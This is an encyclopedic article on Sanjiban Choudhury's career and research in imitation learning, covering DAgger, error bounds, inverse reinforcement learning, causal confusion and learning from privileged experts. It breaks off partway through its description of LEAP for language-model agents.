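# Sanjiban Choudhury on Imitation Learning and Learning from Human Preferences

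## Choudhury's career and the problem of learning from an expert

Sanjiban Choudhury is a roboticist and an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell University. He studies how robots, and more recently agents built on large language models, can learn from people's demonstrations, corrections and preferences. Much of this work belongs to imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's examples instead of from hand-written rules. A well-known weakness of imitation learning is that a learner can copy the expert almost perfectly on recorded examples and still fail badly when it acts alone, because its small mistakes lead it into situations the expert never showed it. Choudhury and his co-authors have studied when this happens and what kind of help from the expert prevents it.

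### Career and awards

Choudhury earned bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology, Kharagpur, and then a master's degree and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, as Ramesh reported in The American Bazaar. The CSAuthors bibliography *Sanjiban Choudhury* lists his 2018 doctoral thesis as *Adaptive Motion Planning*. Motion planning is the computation of a collision-free path for a robot. From 2012 to 2017, according to his web page *Robots*, he developed the planning software for a full-scale autonomous helicopter that flies at 60 meters per second.

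Choudhury was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Washington in 2018 and 2019, according to the alumni list of its Personal Robotics Lab. In 2019 he began working on self-driving vehicles at Aurora Innovation. The robots he lists from 2022 onward learn household tasks from a few demonstrations. At Cornell he leads the PoRTaL group (People and Robots Teaching and Learning). His homepage still listed a second job as a machine learning researcher at Aurora in November 2025, but press reports from early 2026 mention only Cornell.

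Three awards in 2024 supported the group's work. Google funded research on planning with language models, and OpenAI funded alignment research. The U.S. Office of Naval Research awarded $750,000 over three years for robots that carry out long tasks, such as repairing a ship's engine after consulting manuals and instructional videos. New India Abroad's *Sanjiban Choudhury bags Navy Young Investigator Award* reported that 24 of more than 230 applicants received the Navy award. It also quoted Choudhury as saying he hopes to give such a system a completely new task and see what it can do.

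News that Choudhury had won a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty, came in January 2026. NSF's *CAREER* record lists the project as "Watch, Interact, Collaborate: Online Learning Paradigms for Robot Apprentices", with an estimated $615,790 in funding from August 2025 to July 2030. The abstract, which FindGrants reproduces in full, describes robots that learn by watching people, by taking feedback that may be unclear or incomplete, and by working out what a human partner intends. It also notes that demonstrations are difficult to learn from because people show things a robot's body cannot do. The researchers plan tests in homes and greenhouses, on tasks such as cooking together, organizing clutter and managing crops.

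Choudhury's public remarks on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, are brief. On his homepage, he describes his subject as interactive agents that "self-align" through a few interactions with people and their environment. In a lecture shortly before he joined Cornell, summarized in Class Central's *Interactive Imitation Learning*, he similarly stressed that robots must keep learning after deployment and adapt to individual people's preferences. He also thanks OpenAI on his homepage for a "Superalignment Award" and says he plans to use transfer learning, in which training on one task helps with another, so that systems generalize from easy tasks to hard ones. The money probably came from OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program for research on the alignment and safety of AI systems more capable than people. Neither the homepage nor the coverage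 of his awards includes any statement from him on catastrophic risk or AI policy.

### A car that learns to brake

A car learning to brake behind other traffic illustrates the basic terms of imitation learning. Several times a second, its computer reads the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, then sets the brake pressure. The rule that turns readings into brake pressure is the car's **policy**. A **reward** is a number that scores each moment of driving. It might drop when the car gets too close to the vehicle ahead or stops so sharply that the passengers lurch forward. In imitation learning, the car isn't given the reward and learns instead from **demonstrations**, which are recordings of a skilled driver that pair each reading with what the driver did. The imitation gap is the driver's expected total reward minus the car's.

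**Behavioral cloning** is the simplest way to use the recordings. An ordinary supervised learning method fits a policy to the driver's actions, and the car never practices on the road. But a skilled driver brakes early, so the recordings contain almost no moments when the car is both fast and close. If the cloned policy brakes half a second late, the car enters such a moment, for which the policy has almost no training data. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further from anything the driver recorded. The difference between the situations in the training data and those the car meets is called **covariate shift**, and the resulting growth of the imitation gap is called **compounding error**.

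One remedy is an **interactive expert**, such as an instructor who can say how hard to brake when the car is already too close. Another is **inverse reinforcement learning**, which infers a reward from the recordings (the driver always keeps a distance, so closeness is probably bad) and then looks for a policy that does well under that reward, usually by having the car practice on the road or in a simulator. By practicing, the car can learn to brake hard in an emergency even if no recording contains one.

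### How fast errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) sets out the standard bounds. J. Andrew Bagnell later became a frequent co-author of Choudhury's. The bounds assign each step a cost between 0 and 1 instead of a reward. If the task lasts T steps and the cloned policy has probability ε of choosing a different action from the expert in situations the expert visits, the clone's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

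On a drive with 100 braking decisions and an error rate of one per thousand, the chance that the clone goes wrong somewhere along the expert's route is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Once it has gone wrong, it may incur the full cost of 1 at every step, or 100 in all. The expected extra cost is therefore at most 0.1 × 100 = 10. For a drive twice as long, the bound is four times as high, 40.

Ten is a worst case, but quadratic growth does occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it. The program learns from correct previous items but must rely on its own last prediction when used. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula for this example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not spread.

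An interactive expert changes the calculation, because the learner can train on situations that it reaches itself. Suppose the learner's error rate in those situations is ε, and one wrong action, after which the expert takes over, adds at most u to the cost of the rest of the drive. Ross and colleagues compare a drive in which the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest with one in which the expert takes over a step sooner. The two differ by a single decision, which adds at most uε on average. Over T decisions, the total is at most uTε. With u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.1.

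The factor of a hundred between 10 and 0.1 needs some care because the two error rates refer to different situations. One error per thousand is harder to achieve on the learner's own states than on the orderly states an expert visits. The gain also depends on u. A driver who takes over a car that is slightly too close can restore the gap in a second or two, so u is small. If the mistake puts the car into a skid that no driver can correct, u may be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. Choudhury and co-authors later used such differences between problems to distinguish three regimes of covariate shift.

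### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to collect this kind of data. Like behavioral cloning, it starts by fitting a policy to the expert's own trajectories. That policy then drives, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the right action. DAgger adds these labels to all the earlier data, fits a new policy to the whole collection, and repeats. In some versions, the expert makes some of the decisions in the early rounds so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach. At the end, DAgger keeps the policy that does best in validation.

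In one experiment, a human player taught a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart could fall off. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. The cloned policy did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings contained no examples of getting free. DAgger's later rounds added those examples.

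The guarantee for DAgger is slightly weaker than the figure of 0.1 suggests. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of its policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The constant does not grow with the length of the task, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is smaller than 0.1. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss function. In practice, the heavier demand is often on the expert, who must be available in every round to judge situations the learner got into.

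### Learning to plan from an expert that sees the whole map

A computer can meet that demand more easily than a person. The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner received only features of the screen. In *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning*, Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2017) used this kind of expert as the basis for a general method of robot planning.

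Their planner searches a graph whose points are positions of the robot and whose edges are possible movements. At each step it picks a point on the frontier of the search and "expands" it by checking whether the movements leading out of it would cause collisions. These checks take most of the computing time, so a good planner reaches the goal with few expansions. The planner starts without a map and detects obstacles only through these checks. The policy here is the rule that picks the next point to expand.

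During training, however, the maps are available. A "clairvoyant oracle" works backward from the goal on the complete map and computes how far every point really is from it. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a map from a collection typical of the robot's surroundings, with a start and a goal.
2. Run a search in which the oracle makes some of the choices and the current policy the others. The oracle's share shrinks from round to round.
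3. At random moments, pick a random point on the frontier and describe it using only what the search has uncovered so far, such as its distance from the nearest known obstacle.
4. Look up the oracle's true distance for that point, add the pair to all earlier data, and fit the policy again.

The method closely resembles DAgger, but its oracle gives a value for each choice, whereas DAgger's expert gives the right action. The policy can therefore learn that some wrong choices are much worse than others. On a new map, the policy works without the oracle and expands the point it predicts is nearest the goal.

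In a test on a simulated canyon, a helicopter flying at 30 meters per second needed a plan within 200 milliseconds. A*, a classic search algorithm, expanded 2,531 points and took 7,000 milliseconds, while the learned planner expanded 18 and took 100. This was a single test map, and A* does extra work to find a short path, whereas the learned planner needs only a feasible one. A greedy search, which also accepts any feasible path, is a closer comparison, and it expanded 142 points in 500 milliseconds. The learned planner also ran on board a real quadrotor and guided it through a maze of no-fly zones.

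To test covariate shift directly, Choudhury and colleagues also trained a policy by plain supervised learning on searches that the oracle had run alone. On maps with walls and alternating gaps, that policy scored 0.432, or about 2,270 expansions, and the interactive policy scored 0.039, or about 390 (a score of 0 means 200 expansions and 1 means 5,000). But the two were practically equal on maps with several dead-end traps, and an evolutionary search method that used no oracle beat both on maps with a single trap.

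A learner with a partial map cannot reproduce the choices that such an oracle bases on the full map. Choudhury and colleagues prove that it instead learns to imitate a "hallucinating" oracle, which averages the clairvoyant values over every map consistent with the search so far, weighted by probability. That average treats all uncertainty as if it will vanish after the next move, so it gives no credit to an action whose only benefit is information. In their example, a robot in a dark room has to find the door. The best plan is to turn on the light and walk out. The oracle already knows where the door is and never turns on the light, so a robot that imitates it searches in the dark. Path search largely avoids this problem because every expansion both advances the search and reveals some of the map, but the problem takes harder forms with other experts that have privileged information.

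## How much feedback a learner needs to match an expert

Having a human expert answer a learner's questions during training is expensive, and practice in a simulator is often cheaper. Since 2021, Choudhury and his co-authors have studied when practice can replace the expert's answers and when recordings of the expert are enough by themselves.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues sorted imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits every state the learner will reach. They assumed unlimited demonstrations to exclude the effects of scarce data.

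- In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy. With enough recordings, behavioral cloning drives its error to zero, and no mistakes remain to compound.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the learner cannot represent the expert exactly, perhaps because its model is too simple, so some error remains. But the expert visits every state the learner will reach, if only rarely, and the recordings therefore include examples of recovery.
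- In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert and also reaches states that the expert never visits. It then needs an interactive expert.

The Goldilocks regime depends on C, the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the expert does. Suppose the braking car is both fast and close to the vehicle ahead in 2% of its own driving but only 0.1% of the expert's, a ratio of 20. If no state has a higher ratio, C is 20, and cloning adds a cost of at most TCuε, where u is again the maximum cost of one mistake if the expert then takes over. With T = 100, u = 1 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 2, compared with 10 in the worst case and 0.1 with an interactive expert.

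ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) tries to remove the factor C with a simulator and the stored demonstrations. It runs the current policy in the simulator and estimates how much more often the learner visits each recorded state than the expert did. It then refits the policy, weighting each recorded action by that ratio, so the rare moments when the expert was fast and close count 20 times as much. The new policy visits somewhat different states, so ALICE repeats the process and accumulates the results. Other versions compare the states that follow the learner's actions with those that follow the expert's.

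If the estimated ratios are exact, the extra cost is at most uTε, the same form as with an interactive expert. But ε is now the error on the weighted data, and a limited model may be unable to keep it as small. Spencer and colleagues speculated that many real applications fall into the Goldilocks regime but did not measure how many.

Common benchmarks could not settle the matter because cloning already did well on them. With 25 expert trajectories, a cloned policy averaged 5,349 points on a simulated walking task, compared with the expert's 5,496. On another task it slightly outscored the expert, 4,605 to 4,487. The largest shortfall was on a four-legged robot, 3,353 to 4,186, where both scores varied widely. Some earlier papers had reported poor results for cloning, but Spencer and colleagues got reasonable ones when they repeated the experiments with better optimization and different models.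 They concluded that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and called for tests in which the learner cannot fully represent the expert.

### Imitation as a game

A learner that does not know the reward cannot measure its imitation gap directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, treated the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy π, and an adversary picks the function f of states and actions that best tells the learner from the expert. If J(π, f) is the expected total of f when the learner follows π, and the true reward r is one of the functions the adversary may pick, then

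J(expert, r) − J(π, r) ≤ max over f of [J(expert, f) − J(π, f)].

The left side is the imitation gap. The right side is at least as large, because the adversary could always pick r itself. If the adversary can't find a large difference between the learner and the expert, the learner must perform almost as well as the expert, whatever the reward is.

In this version, which matches rewards, the learner must practice so that the adversary can see where its policy leads. Two other versions match **action values**, where the value of an action is the total reward from taking it and then following a given policy to the end. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, splits the imitation gap into one comparison of actions per step, along either the expert's route or the learner's. Off-policy matching follows the expert's recorded route and values each action by the reward the learner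 would get afterward. On-policy matching follows the learner's route and values each action by the reward the expert would get afterward, so someone must say what the expert would do along that route.

| What the learner matches | Practice | Interactive expert | Order of the upper bound | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Yes | No | εT | Most inverse reinforcement learning |
| Off-policy action values | No | No | εT² | Behavioral cloning |
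| On-policy action values | Yes | Yes | εHT | DAgger |

Here ε is the average difference per step that the adversary can still find, once all the functions have the same scale. The off-policy bound has an extra factor of T because one step's reward is at most 1, while an action's value can be as large as T. The recoverability constant H limits how much a single action can change the expert's total reward from then on. It is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to undo a mistake, and it plays the same role as u.

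Swamy and colleagues illustrate the bounds with the CLIFF problem, in which one wrong action sends the learner over a cliff, where it stays until the end and loses a point at every step. Let T = 100 and ε = 0.001. If the learner matches rewards, the adversary's comparison includes the whole fall, during which the learner clearly differs from the expert for about 100 steps. To keep the average difference at 0.001, the learner can fall at the first step with a probability of only about 0.001, so the imitation gap is about 0.1. If the learner matches off-policy values, the comparison includes only the actions it would take on the expert's safe path. A learner that steps off the cliff with probability 0.1 at the first step, and is perfect at the other 99, also has an average difference of 0.001, but its imitation gap is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

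An interactive expert helps little once the learner has fallen off the cliff, because the expert cannot climb out either. H is then about T, so the on-policy bound is no better than the off-policy one. Swamy and colleagues also prove that in some problems of this kind, a learner that chooses the wrong action with probability κ falls short of the expert by on the order of κT², whatever feedback it gets. The learner can discover such mistakes by practicing during training, but it still has to make them less and less often as the task gets longer.

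Reward matching has the best bound and needs no further help from the expert, but it can require a much harder search. If each of 20 steps offers three actions, and every action leads to a new state, there are 3²⁰ routes, or about 3.5 billion. A learner that matches action values chooses among three actions at each of 20 given states, which makes 60 options in all.

### Starting practice from the expert's states

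Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning searches for a new policy each time it revises the reward. In the worst case, the number of practice steps this takes grows exponentially with T, because the only reward may lie at the end of a single route. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) shortens the search by starting the learner's practice in states from the demonstrations. A good policy passes through these states, and the learner does not have to find them itself.

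MMDP (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming) works backward, first training a policy for the last step from states the expert reached at that point. For the step before, it again starts from the expert's states, tries a random action, and follows the already trained policy to the end. NRMM (No-Regret Moment Matching) instead trains one policy for all steps by starting at random times in the demonstrations. For a given accuracy, the number of interactions needed in each round of either method grows only as T³.

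But the imitation gap can still grow as T², and Swamy and colleagues prove that this bound cannot be improved for either method. A learner that always practices from the expert's states may be unprepared for the states its own early mistakes lead to.

MMDP's worst case is no better than cloning's, but MMDP can plan around weaknesses in its own later behavior. In one example, a learner moves along three rows and earns rewards in the top two, while the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's second-step policy sometimes slips down a row. MMDP learns this through practice and moves up at the first step, so a slip only takes it back to the middle row, where it still earns rewards. Cloning copies the expert and stays in the middle, so it sometimes ends up in the bottom row.

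FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) combines the two kinds of practice. Each attempt starts from an expert state with probability α and from the ordinary start otherwise. The learner's imitation gap is at most the smaller of two bounds. One is quadratic in T and depends on the error from expert states, and the other is linear in T and depends on the error from ordinary starts. Swamy and colleagues could not prove that training on the mixture makes either error small. But in experiments with 25 demonstrations per task, FILTER outperformed both cloning and standard inverse reinforcement learning on four of five simulated tasks. On the locomotion tasks, the simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, because cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. An even mix of starts worked better on those tasks than expert starts alone. In mazes, where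 exploration is harder, starting every attempt from an expert state worked best.

All three methods need to place the learner in an arbitrary state. Most simulators allow this, but it is hard to do in a real environment, such as a kitchen that would have to be returned to its state forty seconds into a demonstration. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ren, Swamy and colleagues avoided resetting the real environment this way. They proved that the learner only needs to do as well as the expert on average over the rewards the adversary proposes, rather than find the best policy for each one, so training can concentrate on behavior similar to the expert's. Their algorithm HyPE learns action values from a mixture of expert data and its own. HyPER uses the same mixture to train a model of the environment and performs the resets inside that model.

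The difference was largest in a simulated maze for a four-legged robot, where FILTER and the other earlier interactive methods scored zero. FILTER's earlier success in such mazes had also relied on mixing in expert data. HyPE did worse than cloning unless it could reset the real environment. HyPER beat cloning without real resets, and it reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. HyPER's performance depends on an accurate model, since its bound multiplies the model's errors by T². According to the paper's contribution statement, Swamy proposed the project and derived the central result, Ren ran the experiments, and Choudhury helped advise the project and proved one lemma.

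### Searching for a recovery during the task

These methods use practice only to train a policy. SAILOR, which Jain, Mohta and colleagues introduced in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025), also searches for corrections while the robot is acting. It starts with a diffusion policy, a kind of cloned policy that produces a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It adds a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and a reward model, which scores how much a predicted state resembles the expert's. The robot then repeats four steps:

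1. The diffusion policy proposes the next eight actions.
2. A planner samples 256 changes to that proposal and tries each one in the world model.
3. The reward model scores the predicted states, a second network estimates the score beyond the eighth action, and the planner samples new changes close to the best ones. It does this six times.
4. The robot carries out only the first action of the corrected plan.

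For about the first fifth of practice, the diffusion policy acts alone so that the two models learn about the states its mistakes lead to. After that, the whole system practices. From time to time, the diffusion policy learns to copy the planner's corrections, much as a DAgger learner copies an expert, but no person has to supply them.

Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks from three benchmarks, with 1 to 100 demonstrations depending on the task. On every task and at every dataset size, SAILOR succeeded more often than a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. On three tasks, they gave the diffusion policy 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations, but its success rate leveled off after about 100 and stayed below SAILOR's. An inverse reinforcement learning method without a world model also did worse than SAILOR, even with five times as much practice.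 Sampling eight times as many changes did not make SAILOR worse, though it might have if the planner were exploiting errors in the reward model.

The comparison with extra demonstrations leaves out the time spent on practice. SAILOR practiced for 100,000 to 500,000 steps per task, while the cloned policy did not practice. On a task of putting a can in a bin, where an attempt lasts at most 200 steps, 500,000 steps means at least 2,500 attempts. That many attempts are easy to run in a simulator but slow on a physical robot. Here too, Swamy conceived the project, while Choudhury helped advise it and suggested experiments.

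### Whether cloning is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenged the assumption that cloning has a quadratic disadvantage. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action and is also the standard loss for training language models. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that its policy is one of N candidates available to the learner. With n demonstrations, a maximum total reward of R, and probability at least 1 − δ, the imitation gap is then at most

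8R × log(2N/δ) / n.

The length of the task, T, affects the bound only through R. If each step can earn up to one point, R equals T, so doubling T doubles the bound, whereas under the older analysis it would quadruple the bound.

This is because a learner and an expert that start from the same state go through exactly the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same along the expert's route as along the learner's, and covariate shift does not affect it. A disagreement lowers the total reward by at most R, and the logarithmic loss makes the chance of one shrink in proportion to 1/n, however long the task is. This requires the policy to share its parameters across steps, as most neural networks do. If every step has its own policy, log N grows with T, the quadratic growth can return, and an interactive expert can help.

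Foster and colleagues also construct a problem with two states and easily corrected mistakes in which no algorithm, interactive or not, can reduce the gap below the order of T/n. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap did not grow with the length of the task once they put the rewards on a common scale.

The result is consistent with the three regimes, since a learner that can represent the expert falls in the easy one. But it weakens the usual argument for DAgger, because many experiments use networks that may well be able to represent the expert. Foster and colleagues caution that the conclusion may not hold when the learner cannot represent the expert.

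Robots pose a further difficulty because actions such as steering angles are real numbers, and a learner that comes very close to the expert's angle will almost never match it exactly. The two therefore disagree almost at once by Foster and colleagues' measure, and the bound is uninformative. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study systems in which disturbances die away exponentially fast and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. They prove that, on some of these problems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings alone makes errors that exceed its error on the expert's states by a factor exponential in T.

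The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The recordings are not enough to tell the systems apart, and the actions that keep one stable make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any policy that imitates the expert destabilizes one of the systems, where small errors then grow exponentially.

This is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues' walker, which also had continuous actions, showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues show that cloning can avoid the growth without interaction if the expert's data are spread widely enough over the possible states. In their simulations, diffusion policies accumulated less error than ordinary cloning, and policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better still. But they prove that if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings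 can avoid exponential growth.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, studied learners that cannot represent the expert's policy. An expert may choose among equally good actions in a complicated way that a small network cannot reproduce, even though the values of those actions are simple. Their algorithm, OVI, is a version of on-policy value matching. It runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, and finds the value function that most favors the expert's actions over the learner's. It then shifts the learner toward actions with high values. OVI provably matches the expert's performance if the learner can represent the expert's action values, even if it cannot represent the expert's policy.

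Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough under that condition. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems with only two candidate value functions, where any method without interaction needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. They also show that knowing the reward function cannot replace knowing the values, because even with an interactive expert, a learner may have to explore state by state to find which actions lead to the reward.

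In four simulated control tasks, the expert was a network with two layers of 64 units each, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger both did well at full size but got worse as the learner shrank, while a simplified version of OVI still performed well with two units per layer. DAgger had the same number of rounds of expert answers as OVI, so interaction alone does not explain the difference.

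## When the demonstrator knows or can do more than the learner

Copying a demonstrator can fail even with plenty of recordings. Wind may affect a pilot's recorded steering without being recorded itself. An expert may know where an object is while the robot has to search for it. A person may use five fingers to demonstrate a task to a robot with a simple gripper. Each of these problems has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

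### The dispute over causal confusion

Cloned driving policies often repeat their last action, so a car that has started braking keeps braking. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) attributed this to the policy misidentifying what causes the demonstrator's actions. In their example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the recorded braking from the light. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so it can't prompt the network to start braking. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to predict braking from pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

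To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of cloned policies on two control tasks and three Atari games. These policies needed many more demonstrations to match those without the extra input, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out actions better but scored lower. De Haan and colleagues proposed using a network that can use any subset of its inputs, then searching for the subset that contains only true causes, either by asking the expert or by comparing the rewards earned with different subsets.

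Spencer and colleagues, who described the three regimes of covariate shift, agreed that the failure occurs but did not accept that a confounder causes it. A confounder is a factor that influences two variables and so creates a misleading association between them. De Haan and colleagues had proposed the previous state and action as the confounder, but Spencer and colleagues objected that these are fully observed. The expert's average action in a recorded state is therefore the same as the action it would take if someone placed it in that state.

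On this view, the problem comes from limited data or a limited model. Suppose a driver makes 100 decisions and changes pedals four times. The rule "repeat the last action" is right 96 times, but a learner that follows it never starts or stops braking. Once the learner drives, each mistake becomes an input to its next decision, so this is a case of covariate shift.

The disagreement is partly about words, since many statisticians also call an observed common cause a confounder, but it affects the choice of remedy. If Spencer and colleagues are right, a learner may only need wider coverage or better weighting of its data, and some of de Haan and colleagues' policies did catch up with more demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues conceded that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) had treated the repetition of past actions as a form of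 causal confusion in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) still wrote of "observed confounders" in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*.

### Hidden wind

A year after that exchange, *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) examined a confounder that really is hidden. A quadcopter pilot tries to fly straight in wind. The wind pushes the aircraft off course and, because it persists, also alters the next recorded action. The recordings can then show an aircraft left of its course turning further left, although the pilot meant to turn right.

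In a simplified example of this effect, the pilot always intends to correct half of any offset from the course. The earlier flight path leaves the aircraft one meter to the right (+1) or left (−1) of the course, and a gust then adds either +1 or −1 meter to both the position and the recorded correction. All four combinations are equally common.

| Offset from earlier path | Gust | Current offset | Intended correction | Recorded correction |
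|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 | 0 |

A clone averages the recorded corrections at each current offset. The average is zero at all three offsets, so the clone learns never to correct its course. Grouping the rows by the earlier path instead cancels out the gusts within each group. The two rows that begin with +1 have an average offset of +1 and an average correction of −0.5. In the other two, the signs are reversed. In both groups, the average correction matches the pilot's actual rule, which is to correct half the offset.

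The earlier state is used here as an **instrumental variable**, a tool from econometrics. It must be independent of the hidden cause, influence the current state, and affect the action only through that state. Swamy and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea. DoubIL first clones the expert and uses the clone to simulate one step from each recorded state. The simulated state does not reflect the gust that affected the recorded next action, so a second round of cloning, on simulated states paired with recorded next actions, can recover the expert's rule. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains an adversary to predict the learner's errors from the previous state, and adjusts the learner's policy until the adversary can no longer predict them.

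Both algorithms came closer to the expert than cloning did on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated robots. With enough data, they nearly matched the expert on the robots. The method assumes that the disturbance adds to the expert's action. If the wind lasts longer, the algorithms must use a state from further back, which predicts the current state less well and loosens the guarantee. The bound on the imitation gap still grows as T².

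### Working out what the expert knows

Privileged information is what the expert has during training but the learner will not have when it acts. Sometimes the learner can work it out while acting. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) examines this case with a guessing problem.

A room has five doors, and only the expert knows which one is safe. Opening a wrong door does no harm, and the learner can try again. After each try, a signal indicates whether the door was the safe one, but it is wrong 20% of the time. In the recordings, the expert opens the safe door 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time.

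The learner opens door 1, and the signal indicates that it is the wrong door. Based on the signal alone, door 1 has a weight of 0.2 and each other door 0.8, so the probability that door 1 is safe is 0.2 / 3.4, or about 6%. But a cloned policy treats its own guess as evidence, as if the expert had made it. Door 1 then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and each other door 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02, so the probability is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. After a second failure at the same door, the probability rises to 95%, so the clone keeps opening it.

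If the signal were wrong only 1% of the time, the clone's estimate after one failure would be 8%, and the clone would move on. In simulations, Swamy and colleagues likewise found that a small change in either error rate could determine whether cloning matched the expert after 2,000 tries or stayed at one success in five. The on-policy learner matched the expert in every setting except the one where the signal carried no information.

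Practice in the environment produces histories in which the early actions are the learner's own guesses, so the learner can find out that those actions are not evidence of which door is safe. Swamy and colleagues prove that an on-policy learner's average imitation gap per step can shrink to zero as the task gets longer, provided that the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. The result holds for learners with an interactive expert and for learners that match rewards through practice alone. The corresponding bound for cloning adds up every error from the start of the task.

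In another experiment, a simulated runner could not see its target speed, only whether it was running too slow or too fast. Access to the last five steps made the cloned policy worse, while the DAgger policy did not decline sharply. These control experiments did not include a learner that practiced without an expert.

### When the learner must explore first

Now suppose that opening a wrong door ends the attempt, and that a note across the room names the safe door. A safe exit earns 1 point, and reading the note subtracts 0.1. The expert walks straight to the safe door and earns 1. A learner that copies the expert skips the note, so it picks a door at random and earns 0.2 on average, while a learner that reads the note first earns 0.9.

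An interactive expert doesn't solve the problem. Like the planning oracle that never turns on the light, it sends the learner straight to the safe door and never to the note. If the learner happened to read the note, the expert's answers would teach it to follow the note, but the learner has no reason to read it.

*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which Choudhury co-wrote, calls such experts "impossibly good" because no learner without their information can reproduce what they do. The paper gives criteria an expert must meet for a learner to find its own best policy from the expert's advice alone. For other experts, it proposes ELF Distillation, which also uses rewards from the environment. In the room with five doors, the learner could discover from rewards that reading the note helps. ELF Distillation outperformed strong baselines in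 grid worlds and Doom-based environments.

Kim, Chin and co-authors at Cornell considered a robot that searches three closed boxes for a coin, with a teacher that knows where the coin is. As Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*, with DAgger, situations that look identical to the student get conflicting labels, and the student learns to dither between boxes. They offer two alternatives:

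- CritiQ asks for help only in states that the student reaches and the teacher has not visited. It finds them with a network trained to tell the teacher's attempts from the student's.
- ReTRy uses reinforcement learning. It runs the teacher from states the student has reached, then starts the student's practice from states along those recoveries.

Kim and colleagues report that both methods beat standard teacher-student training in simulation and on real robots. But their analysis overstates the case against DAgger, because it adds an error term in every round and the sum grows without limit, while the student can disagree with the teacher at most 100% of the time. The result also doesn't contradict the earlier success of on-policy learning with hidden contexts, because that learner remembers its past observations, while the student in their formal model acts only on the current one.

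Another solution is to withhold the information from the expert. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), demonstrators who lack some of the task's details have to explore, so their recordings show how to explore. Policies cloned from these recordings did better on unseen tasks than policies cloned from fully informed experts, in video games and in peg insertion with a real robot.

### A teacher for language-model agents

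Choudhury took these ideas from robots to language models with LEAP (Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege), which Choudhury and Sodhi (2025) introduced in *Better Than Your Teacher*. An agent built on a language model first learns from demonstrations, and then LEAP repeats four steps:

1. The student attempts a set of training tasks and writes a reason and an action at each step.
2. A teacher model receives the failed attempts together with hidden information, such as where the objects are.
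3. The teacher writes better reasons and actions for the situations the student reached, under instructions not to reveal what it knows.
4. The student trains on these corrections and all the earlier data.

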